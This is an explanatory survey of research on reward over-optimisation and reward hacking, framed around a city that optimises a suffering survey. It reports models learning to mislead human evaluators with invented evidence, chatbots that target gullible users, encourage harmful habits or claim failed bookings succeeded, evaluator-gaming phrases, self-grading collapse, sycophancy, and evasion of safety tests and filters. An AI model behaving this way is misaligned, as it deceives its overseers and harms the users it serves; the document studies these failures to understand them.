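### Over-optimisation curves

The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to know how the true score changes as a system optimises a proxy. Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model instead and called its ratings the gold score. They then trained smaller reward models to imitate it and optimised language models against these proxies.

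They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, they found that the gain in the gold score was close to

*d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning,

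where α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-*n*, the gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted what happened with 60,000.

Larger proxies and more training data led to better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold score mainly to extremal failure, because the optimised answers became less and less like those the proxies had trained on. Regressional failure with bell-curve errors could not explain the decline, because it would never make the gold score fall.

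For the city, these curves correspond to the difference between predicted and actual survey answers, but they don't cover the difference between those answers and the suffering. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that people's ratings can miss what people really want, and that their setup leaves this out. They also consider their models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately and warn that the curves might not hold for stronger ones.

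Some developers now train language models directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that performance still rises and then falls with this method, and that the reinforcement learning formula fits the curve well. The language model GPT-4 was the judge, so this evidence also depends on a stand-in for people.

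Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far to push a proxy given the amount of data behind it. Write *M* for the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* for the KL divergence allowed. In their model, the best possible gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*).

Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, letting the system move further away gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. Adding data helps only slowly because of the logarithm. Doubling a gain limited by data requires log *M* to be four times as large, for example by going from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion.

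The experiments again used a large reward model in place of people, and raised *M* from 600 to 300,000. The peak gain followed the predicted curve closely, and growth in proportion to *M* or √*M* fitted much worse. With the smallest proxy, the predicted curve could not be distinguished from growth in proportion to log *M*. More survey answers would therefore let the city optimise a little harder, but would not help against coaxing.

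### Should optimisation have a limit?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers cannot find the turning point in advance. Training never achieves its objective exactly, because data, computing power and models are finite, and the objective never captures exactly what the developers want. According to the results on tails, whether these errors are harmless depends on how they are distributed. Developers would need a mathematical description of the true goal to work out that distribution, and they use proxies because they don't have one. Maier and colleagues think harmful over-optimisation is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, and they expect strongly optimised agents to resist correction. They therefore propose limiting optimisation, either by stopping training early, with a safety margin, or by restricting what the model can represent.

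The weakest step in the argument is from an unknown distribution of errors to a harmful one, since an unknown distribution could also be benign. Maier and colleagues reply that human preferences are complex and a proxy leaves many of them out, so errors have many ways to grow. This makes harm more plausible but does not show that it is the default. There is also a practical difficulty, because nobody can tell whether a particular limit is safely below the breaking point if they can't locate that point.

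Gao and colleagues could see where their curves turned because they had the gold score. A city that measured suffering separately could likewise watch for the point at which reports keep improving but suffering stops falling. Neth suggests stopping when the true value starts to fall, then looking for a better proxy, but points out that harm may appear late or have another cause. For instance, a flu epidemic could raise suffering in a month when the system was working well.

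## Have trained systems learned to win good ratings without earning them?

In experiments, trained systems have learned to win good ratings without earning them, and this has probably also happened in at least one product with hundreds of millions of users. Proving it requires a way to check the target quantity without asking the people who give the ratings, which the city lacks. The clearest evidence therefore comes from tasks with known answers.

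### Wrong answers that look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), measured how often language models were right and how often people thought they were right. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote a short program to solve a problem. To check the model's work, the researchers had an answer key for the reading questions and an average of 34 tests for each program.

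The rewards came from stand-ins for human judges. For reading, the researchers trained one model against a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on this kind of question. They trained another against a reward model built from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two chatbots. For programming, they had too few human ratings to build a reward model. A pilot study showed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the set.

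Wen and colleagues then paid people to judge answers the models gave before and after training, using 250 questions per task. Experienced readers had three minutes per question, and programming students had ten minutes per program, which they could run. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody told them which model they were judging.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
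|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after training | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

People approved more answers, but the models were barely more accurate. With the task-specific reward, readers were wrong on more than half the reading questions, which is worse than chance. Lang and colleagues' theory describes this kind of overestimate, which appeared here in real people.

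The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. A few gullible people did not account for the result either, since error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the readers under the two rewards and for 90% of the programmers. The researchers also trained models on actual correctness instead. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the flawed rewards probably caused the problem.

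Before training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were often self-contradictory. Training made the arguments more consistent and the invented evidence more convincing. In one case, a model supported its answer with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained models also wrote programs that were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set.

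These models had never received a rating from the people they misled. The reward models and simple tests had the same weaknesses as human judges, so a model that learned to exploit them could also exploit people. A city that trained its system only on predicted survey answers might therefore still produce messages that mislead real residents.

The experiment used small models, tight time limits and yes-or-no verdicts, and people with more time would presumably have caught more mistakes. It is also unclear whether the models in any sense registered that their answers were wrong. Wen and colleagues tried a detector for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code, but it did little better than guessing on these models.

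### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

Most requests for advice have no correct answers to grade against, so Williams and colleagues studied them by training chatbots on simulated users' approval. Companies have reasons to train on their own users' ratings: they are free, they reflect what keeps customers coming back, and they let a chatbot adapt to each person.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, it held thousands of conversations with simulated users, and a second language model, told to put itself in the user's place, rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down. They then used a method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization to make replies like those in the first group more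 likely and replies like those in the second less likely. They repeated this process until the ratings stopped rising.

They did this in four settings.

| Setting | Simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to return to a harmful habit, such as drug use or gambling, and rewards encouragement | To encourage the habit, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | Cannot see that the booking tool has failed, and dislikes hearing about errors | To claim success, to talk the user out of booking, or to carry on as if nothing had gone wrong |
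| Advice | Is unsure whether to do something harmful, and enjoys it at first if they do | To leave out the risks, so that many more users went ahead |
| Politics | Reveals a political opinion in a question | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

At the start, the model almost always behaved well in every setting except advice and politics. It had some lapses when giving advice, and it already tended to agree with users about politics. Within a few rounds, harmful replies became much more common, according to a third language model acting as judge. Models from another family, Gemma-2, changed in the same way, including one with more than three times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

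In one conversation from the advice setting, a simulated organ transplant patient was thinking of skipping a dose of anti-rejection medication. The trained chatbot replied that missing one dose probably wouldn't make much difference. The patient skipped it and wrote back about feeling free. Any harm to the new organ would come long after the conversation, too late to affect the rating.

The booking setting resembles Lang and colleagues' example of an assistant that hides error messages, but here the behaviour emerged from training an actual language model.

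### Singling out the users who can be swayed

In these first experiments, harmful replies could win over every simulated user. That is unrealistic for therapy, because many people would rather hear a hard truth than have a chatbot encourage an addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into "gameable" users, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and others who rewarded good advice. The chatbot saw notes about each user, supposedly from earlier conversations, which described gameable users as easily led and the others as independent.

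Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harm in that group while treating nearly everyone else properly. In one test, two versions of a man called Mateo, one independent and one gullible, sent the same message about losing his temper with his staff and wife. The chatbot offered to help the independent Mateo explore the causes of his anger, but it told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

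*On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs*, a discussion of the experiments, suggests that the number of gameable users matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if very little of its training data mentions the city, and it can likewise learn about a small group of users if it sees enough of them. The later conference version of the paper, by Williams and colleagues, says more cautiously that training *can* produce this targeting and that the incentive depends partly on how easy gameable users are to identify.

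Follow-up experiments, in which half the users were gameable, tested how much of a clue the chatbot needed to tell the two groups apart. In one, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to distinguish them faster than it had from descriptions of gullibility, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made the safety-trained model more careful. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot had to judge from the conversation itself. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

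Each conversation in these experiments had its own rating. If the city's system also learned from each resident's answer, it could find out who gives in to threats and threaten only them. If it received only the city's monthly average, lowering the answers of 2% of residents by 2 points would improve its score by just 0.04, which ordinary variation from month to month would probably hide.

### Tests and filters that missed the problem

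Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety examples into the training data. This made little difference, even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data.

Standard tests failed to detect the harmful behaviour in the finished chatbots. Before training, the model scored 0.14 and 0.31 on two tests of sycophancy and 0.12 on a test of toxic language, where higher scores are worse. The chatbot that had learned to target 2% of users scored 0.13, 0.30 and 0.10. A therapy chatbot trained with added safety examples scored even better, at 0.06, 0.24 and 0.04, but it continued to encourage harmful habits. The tests did not trigger the behaviour because their questions contained no clues that the user was gameable. One reader suggested adding such clues to the tests, and the researchers replied that this would probably catch some of the harm but not all of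 it.

They also had a language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This helped in some settings, but in booking the chatbot only changed tactics. It stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began discouraging users from booking. When one user wanted a film festival pass but wondered whether subtitles would be tiring, the chatbot said they could be and suggested starting with a shorter film, without mentioning that the booking system was down.

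The filter failed in two ways. In booking and advice, it often did not recognise subtle steering as harmful. In therapy and politics, it removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to produce them. Among the borderline conversations that remained, the slightly more harmful ones probably received better ratings, and the researchers suspect that the chatbot extrapolated from that pattern. If so, removing the worst examples from the data is not enough, because the ratings of milder ones can still reward harmful behaviour.

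Reading the chatbot's reasoning might not have helped an inspector much. When the researchers asked a trained therapy chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme case, the notes included a claim that thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user, yet only one of 20 replies advised against taking it. Williams and colleagues caution that this written reasoning may not reflect how the chatbot actually produced its replies.

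These results depend on simulated users. The researchers told those users what to reward, made the booking tool fail every time, and had harmful choices feel good at first. The experiments show that training can find and exploit such users if they exist, but they don't measure how many real people would rate a chatbot this way. In three of the four settings, the same small model played both chatbot and user, which may have made the user easier to please. Repeating the experiment with people struggling with addiction would be hard to justify ethically. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were real people, but they judged programs and answers to reading questions, where mistakes harmed nobody.

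### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, something similar happened with real users. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week according to OpenAI's first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it not only flattered people but also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

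The update combined several changes, including new ways of using people's feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and more recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thought useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs ratings probably made the shift larger because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. In the first post, as reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

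The automated tests OpenAI ran before releasing the update generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it when their ratings and usage were compared with those for the old version. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the test results and user data were favourable, and later called this the wrong decision.

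The trial with users could not be an independent check, because it relied partly on the same kind of rating that had gone into the reward. The city would make the same mistake if it trained its system on the survey and then checked the results by giving the survey to a new sample of residents who had all received the same messages. OpenAI's expert testers were more useful because they were not reporting whether they had enjoyed the conversation.

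By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The episode lasted less than a week, partly because the flattery was obvious. Users would have had more trouble noticing a chatbot that flattered only the most receptive 2% of them.

The episode is weaker evidence about causes than the experiments are. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the company had changed several things at once. It did not publish a comparison in which only the thumbs ratings differed, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

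### Do people prefer the advice that serves them worse?

Training on ratings is most dangerous when people give higher ratings to replies that leave them worse off. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people do this by measuring both how they rated a chatbot and how its advice affected their judgment.

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 widely used models endorsed what a user had done. On general requests for advice, the models did so 47% more often on average than people answering the same questions. The researchers then took 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of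 statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as deceiving someone. The models tested were available in 2025, and newer ones have since replaced most or all of them. Forum votes are also an imperfect standard, and the researchers note that the ones they used probably reflect American norms.

Two experiments with about 800 people each then compared sycophantic and non-sycophantic advice. In the first, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel from the forum and read one randomly assigned reply. In the second, they described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards, they rated on 7-point scales how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

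| Sycophantic advice compared with the other kind | Imagined quarrel | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 2.04 points higher | 1.04 points higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 1.45 points lower | 0.49 points lower |
| Rated quality of the advice | 9% higher | 9% higher |

People also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. At least in the imagined quarrels, where the forum had agreed that the person was wrong, people gave higher ratings to the chatbot that made their judgment worse. A company that trained on these ratings would reward advice that left people less willing to apologise. The researchers set the chatbots' behaviour themselves, so the experiments show that ratings create this incentive, but not that training follows it. Wen and colleagues' results and the GPT-4o episode suggest that training often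 does.

The results for people's own conflicts are harder to interpret. Nobody had established who was at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also compared two kinds of advice, so part of the difference may come from the other chatbot persuading people that they were wrong. The researchers measured intentions straight after the conversation and did not find out whether anyone went on to apologise or whether the relationship suffered.

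People may have been less willing to apologise because the sycophantic chatbot's replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. A reply can have this effect without saying anything false, so checking replies for accuracy would not necessarily catch it.

A later trial, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), tested whether warning labels help people who use a sycophantic chatbot. It measured how much people trusted the chatbot, how objective its replies seemed and how likely people were to use it again, along with the kinds of outcomes that Cheng and colleagues had studied. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

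This complicates the earlier test for manipulation, whether a message would still work if residents knew why the system had sent it. If people can recognise flattery and still be moved by it, a general label on the city's messages might make residents trust the system less without making their survey answers more accurate. But residents might react more strongly to a full explanation of how the system had chosen its compliments.

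## What happens when the system supplies the answers itself?

Human ratings are expensive, so developers often use a language model's ratings instead. Some have the model being trained rate its own work, which is self-training in the strict sense. The city does this when it trains its system on survey answers that the system itself predicted.

As with human ratings, the clearest evidence comes from tasks with known answers, in this case mostly mathematics.

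### Grading by majority vote

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a model on maths problems without using the correct answers. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to each of 16 problems.
2. Software sorts the solutions to each problem by their final answer.
3. The software treats the commonest answer as correct.
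4. Solutions with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely.

A model can improve this way even though it receives no new information from outside. Suppose a model gives only two different answers to each problem, one 60% of the time and the other 40%. The more common answer is right on 70% of problems, and the less common one is right on the rest. A single attempt is then right 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of the time. If training makes the model always give its more common answer, its accuracy rises to 70%. But on the 30% of problems where that answer is wrong, its accuracy falls from 40% to zero. The average reward rises from 0.6 to 1 whether the more common answer is right or wrong.

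The real gains were larger and carried over to competition problems the model had not trained on. On each of three training sets, peak accuracy was about double the starting accuracy. On two, the self-graded model did about as well as one trained on the correct answers. On the third, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, it reached 75% of the other model's final performance.

On that harder set, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. At the same time, the self-computed reward and the KL divergence from the original model suddenly jumped. When the researchers read the solutions, they found nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem.

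The reward measures agreement among the 32 solutions, so a model that answers 7 to every problem earns the maximum reward. Agreement was a useful proxy at first because the model tended to be more consistent on problems it could solve. It stopped being useful once the model learned to give consistent answers without solving anything. Similarly, if the city rewarded its model of residents for predicting the same answer on repeated tries, the model could earn the maximum reward by predicting a 4 for everyone.

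The collapse did not happen when Shafayat and colleagues trained the model directly on a test of only 30 problems. The model settled on a single answer for nearly every problem, but the answers still differed from problem to problem, and accuracy stayed high. The researchers suggest that training had nothing left to reinforce. It compares each solution's reward with the average for the same problem, so once all 32 solutions agree, every reward equals the average. A large set keeps supplying new problems on which the solutions disagree, and giving the same answer to everything is an easy way to end the disagreement.

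They also tried three ways of avoiding the collapse. The first was to stop training at the peak, which they could locate using correct answers to just 1% of the problems. The second was to train on only the easiest third of the problems. This delayed the collapse, and it required no correct answers if they chose the problems on which the model's initial answers were most consistent. The third was to take a majority vote of the original model's answers once and use the results as a fixed answer key. This kept training stable and worked about as well as taking a new vote every round. A model can't gain by answering 7 to everything if the key was fixed before training began, but the key keeps any mistakes the original model made.

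### Getting the evaluator to say "Yes"

Another method is to ask a model whether the work is any good. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained one model, the generator, to solve grade-school maths problems. A second model, the evaluator, read each problem and solution and then faced the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was

log P("Yes"),

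the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator would answer "Yes". It is 0 if the evaluator is certain to say "Yes" and becomes more negative as "Yes" becomes less likely. In the main experiment, the generator was also its own evaluator, so the evaluator changed as training went on.

Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% in a short training run, almost exactly as it did for a comparison model trained on the correct answers. When the researchers continued training long after accuracy had levelled off, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions had become formulaic text that had little to do with the problem. Some included the phrase "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and others repeated the final answer over and over. Rentschler and Roberts think the generator was exploiting acquiescence bias, survey researchers' term for respondents'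 tendency to agree with whatever they are asked.

This closely resembles the survey example. The evaluator corresponds to the respondent and a "Yes" to a low number on the city's scale, and training produced wording that got a "Yes" without a correct solution. The main difference is that the evaluator could have checked the solution by redoing the sum, while a resident reports on her own state. The researchers also had an answer key, without which they would have seen only a steadily improving reward.

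Adding evaluators did not help much. When Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of the generator and three unchanging models from other developers, the reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed because the generator found formulas that most of the evaluators would accept. Averaging could not remove a weakness they shared, just as surveying more residents doesn't help the city when all of them have received the same message. A single unchanging evaluator wasn't always enough either. With two of the models they tried in this role, accuracy peaked and then began to fall.

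A small amount of ground truth did help. The researchers showed the evaluator the correct answer to some problems before asking their question. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of the problems and declined only slightly at 1%. They suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's standard for correctness.

The logarithm may also explain why so few checks were enough. Suppose an empty but persuasive solution gets a "Yes" with probability 0.99 if the evaluator doesn't have the answer, and 0.001 if it does. A sound solution gets a "Yes" with probability 0.95 in both cases.

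| Average reward | Persuasive solution | Sound solution |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm, no known answers | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Logarithm, 1% known answers | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| Plain probability, 1% known answers | 0.98 | 0.95 |

When the reward is the logarithm of the probability, the persuasive solution loses more from being caught once in a hundred times than it gains from the other 99. If the reward were the plain probability, the persuasive solution would still earn the higher reward. The city could choose its formula just as carefully, but it would also need to know how much one resident in a hundred really suffers, and it has no answer key for that.

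### Where self-grading has worked

Self-grading doesn't always end in collapse. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) used Countdown, a number puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, one solution is (7 × 3) − 2. One copy of a small model solved the puzzles and another copy judged the solutions, but training changed only the solver.

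The researchers wrote four versions of the judge's instructions. Early in training, the judge caught nearly all wrong solutions with every version. Later, under the three less explicit versions, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and the judge's scores diverged from those of a program that checked the arithmetic. Under the most explicit version, the judge's scores continued to agree with the program's, and the model improved by about 20%, as much as it did when the program supplied the reward.

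A judge can also make mistakes without ruining the training. On calculus problems, the judge wrongly accepted or rejected about 10% of solutions, and the model still improved. In another experiment, the model wrote its own practice problems, solved them and trained on the judge's verdicts. It then scored 43% on a qualifying exam for a university integration contest, 8% better than before and slightly ahead of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

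These successes were probably due in part to the judge seeing only the final answer, so the model's commentary could not influence the verdict. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, the evaluator read the whole solution, including the assurances that it was correct. Simonds and colleagues also chose tasks in which checking a solution, such as confirming that 21 − 2 is 19, is much easier than finding one. In the city's case, finding out whether a treatment has relieved someone's suffering may be harder than providing the treatment. The researchers leave open whether, as models become more capable, they will get better at fooling judges faster than judges get better at catching them.

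The question put to the evaluator also matters. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts gave the generator the correct answer along with each problem during training, then replaced it with a random answer in the test. Models rewarded for correct answers had learned to argue for whatever answer they were given. When the evaluator was instead asked whether the reasoning led logically from the problem to the answer, the model mostly ignored the false answer and solved more than 80% of the test problems.

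In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team trained a model to predict what a computer would display after a given command, and another language model scored the predictions. The predictor learned to insert praise for itself into the predicted display, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. The city's model of its residents could similarly learn to make imaginary survey replies sound convincing if a judge scored them. The Qwen Team took a tenth of the reward from programs that check predictions automatically, and required an exact match wherever the correct output was predictable. They also showed the judge only the prediction itself.

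### A model that reports its own suffering

Respondents to the survey answer questions about themselves, and some researchers now ask language models similar questions because they worry that AI systems might one day suffer. The target quantity is then the model's own suffering, if it has any, and the proxy is what the model reports.

The city's system has to do something to a resident to change the resident's answer, but developers can change a model's answer by training the model on different examples. Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that if distress in a model's replies counts as a sign of poor welfare, reinforcement learning from human feedback can raise or lower that distress. This can happen without anyone intending it. If customers give low ratings to a chatbot that complains about dull work, training will remove the complaints. If users of a companion app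 like to hear that the chatbot misses them, training will produce more reports of loneliness.

A small amount of training can have wide effects. Xiao and colleagues cite an experiment by Chua and co-workers, who trained an advanced model on about 600 questions and answers in which it claimed to be conscious. The model's expressed preferences then shifted on 20 subjects the examples had not mentioned, including being shut down and having its thoughts monitored. A single instruction at the start of a conversation could produce similar effects without training.

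Training a model to report less suffering is feedback tampering under the earlier distinction, because it makes a lasting change to the respondent. It is also harder to detect than the messages about torture. Careful questions might reveal that the woman with back pain has changed her scale, but training can also change a model's answers to such questions.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls a broader version of this difficulty the gaming problem. It concerns sentience, the capacity to have feelings such as pain and pleasure. Scientists investigate sentience in animals by looking for behavior that pain would explain. For example, an injured fish may change its behavior for a long time and return to normal when given a painkiller. This is evidence partly because the fish has not learned from people how a creature in pain behaves. A language model has learned from human writing, which includes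 many descriptions of pain, so it can produce the expected signs whether or not it feels anything, even without intending to deceive anyone.

A model's statement that it has no feelings is also little evidence that it has none, because developers can train it to say so. The city's survey was informative before anyone tried to influence the answers, but language models never had such a period, because the training that made them able to answer also shaped what they would say.

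### Inputs that make models report happiness

In *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and his co-workers at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, tried to get around this problem by comparing several measures of what they call functional wellbeing. They define this as the extent to which a model behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad. They take no position on whether the models are conscious.

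The philosopher Iwan Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, explains the method in detail. The researchers gave a model the records of two conversations, laid out as if it had taken part in both, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". From many such choices, they estimated how much the model liked each experience. Their statistical method gives every experience an average value and a spread. If experience A has average *a* and spread *σ*, and experience B has average *b* and spread *τ*, then

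P(A chosen over B) = Φ((*a* − *b*) / √(*σ*² + *τ*²)),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. If A's average is 1 higher than B's and both spreads are 1, the model should choose A about 76% of the time.

On this scale, conversations in which users reflected on something positive in their lives scored 2.30. Tedious tasks scored −0.33, and attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules scored −1.63. The researchers also asked models to rate, from 1 to 7, how happy each experience had made them. Across 42 models, these ratings correlated with the values estimated from choices at an average of 0.47, so either measure accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in the other. According to *AI Wellbeing*, the measures agreed more closely in larger models.

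The researchers then searched for text and images that a model would choose over almost anything else, without changing the model itself. They called these inputs euphorics. One text euphoric describes sunlight through leaves, the smell of fresh bread and the company of good friends. The image euphorics look like noise to people, but models described them as showing kittens, hearts and smiley faces, which recalls Yudkowsky's dispute with Hibbard. In contrived comparisons, models chose a text euphoric over saving a human life. *New Research on AI Wellbeing*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reports that models preferred inputs about cosy afternoons to curing cancer.

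The search for euphorics used only the models' choices between two options, but the euphorics it found also raised the models' self-reported happiness and made their replies more positive. The Center for AI Safety takes this as evidence that the measures reflect "a shared underlying construct".

There is a good argument for that reading. When optimisation exploits a flaw in one proxy, that proxy usually stops agreeing with other measures of the same thing, as the evaluator's verdicts stopped agreeing with the answer key. If the choices had depended on some quirk of the A-or-B format, a search this intense would probably have found the quirk and changed the choices without changing the ratings. Since the ratings changed too, the measures probably do share a cause.

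### What is the common cause?

The common cause need not be anything like happiness. Williams argues that the evidence doesn't distinguish feelings from alternatives such as preferences, value judgments, beliefs about feelings and role-play. An actor can keep track of how much pain a character is in without being in pain. Likewise, a model that has only learned which scenes people call happy would choose the text about sunlight and bread, give it a 7 and reply cheerfully. The questions encourage such answers by asking about happiness and showing the model a record of a conversation as though it were a memory.

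Studying the models' internal activity hasn't settled the matter. Ren and his co-workers could predict a model's choices from this activity with 82.9% accuracy, almost as well as from the values fitted to the choices themselves (84.6%). The activity contained this information before anyone asked the model to choose. This suggests that the choices aren't just an accident of how the model words its answers, but preferences or beliefs about happiness would also leave traces in its internal activity.

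Iwan Williams also discusses a study in which Anthropic researchers found patterns of internal activity in one model that corresponded to 171 emotions. The patterns affected behavior. For instance, strengthening the one for desperation made the model more likely to resort to blackmail in a test. But the model used much the same patterns for its own apparent emotions as for those of users and fictional characters. Finding the pattern for sadness therefore doesn't show that the model is sad, because the pattern may represent the sadness of a user or character.

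Xiao and colleagues have a more general objection. When a patient says she is in pain and her stress hormones and behavior are consistent with that, the agreement is good evidence, because someone who had coached her to complain could not also have adjusted her hormones. In a language model, the same training shapes the choices, the ratings, the tone of the replies and the internal activity, so it can make them all agree without changing the state they are supposed to reveal. Chua and co-workers' experiment looks rather like the one with euphorics, since in both cases pressure on one kind of answer changed others. The Center for AI Safety sees this wider effect as evidence that it has found something real, while Xiao and colleagues see it as evidence that training can move every indicator at once.

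These readings can be compatible. A model might have a single learned character that affects everything it says about itself, which would be both a real common cause and a product of training. The objection shows that agreement between the measures isn't enough to establish that the model has feelings, but not that the agreement is meaningless or that training produced it in the models the Center tested. Evolution also shaped both human pain and its expression, although it didn't select for better answers to questionnaires.

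Xiao and colleagues argue that no outside event would expose a bad measure of AI welfare. They contrast this with a Michigan fraud-detection system that wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of cheating on unemployment benefits. The victims sued, and the state had to change the system. If a suffering model wrongly received a good welfare score, people might not notice. Xiao and colleagues therefore oppose using such scores to decide whether a company may release a model. They take no position on whether an AI system could suffer.

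This concern is practical because the Center already publishes an index that compares models by the share of their experiences that are not clearly negative. Larger models score lower than smaller ones in the same family. To move up the index, a company could give its model fewer distressing tasks, but it might be cheaper to train the model to choose and rate more positively. American hospitals faced a similar temptation when they published their patients' pain scores, but other people could examine those patients.

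*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) partially answers the objection. It proposes three tests for when to attribute a state of functional welfare to a model, and argues that such a state can help predict what the model will do. For example, a history of rejected work may lower the state and make some unsafe actions more likely. If the prediction fails, the measure is wrong, so behavior provides an outside check. But this checks only the state's effects on behavior, and a state could predict behavior perfectly without being felt.

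The paper also cites work that found a "pain direction" in 25 models, which is a pattern of internal activity that responds to harm aimed at the model. Some were base models, which have learned from text but have not yet been trained to act as assistants, so it is less likely that the later training created the pattern. The gaming problem remains, because base models also learn from human descriptions of pain.

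Comparing what models say with what they do leaves the same uncertainty. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) combined verbal and behavioral tests and concluded that measuring welfare looked feasible, but its authors were unsure whether their methods had measured it.

### Changing the state and asking about it

A more direct test is to change something inside a model and see whether its report changes too. Unlike the city's survey, this gives the researcher one fact about the model's state that doesn't depend on the model's answer.

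*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes such a test on models from two families, Qwen and Llama. The researchers added patterns associated with pain, sadness and other conditions to the models' internal activity, then had the models choose among eleven descriptions of their state. Some models named the injected condition, but in most cases a control that received only the text named it just as often, so the text was enough to explain most of the apparently correct reports.

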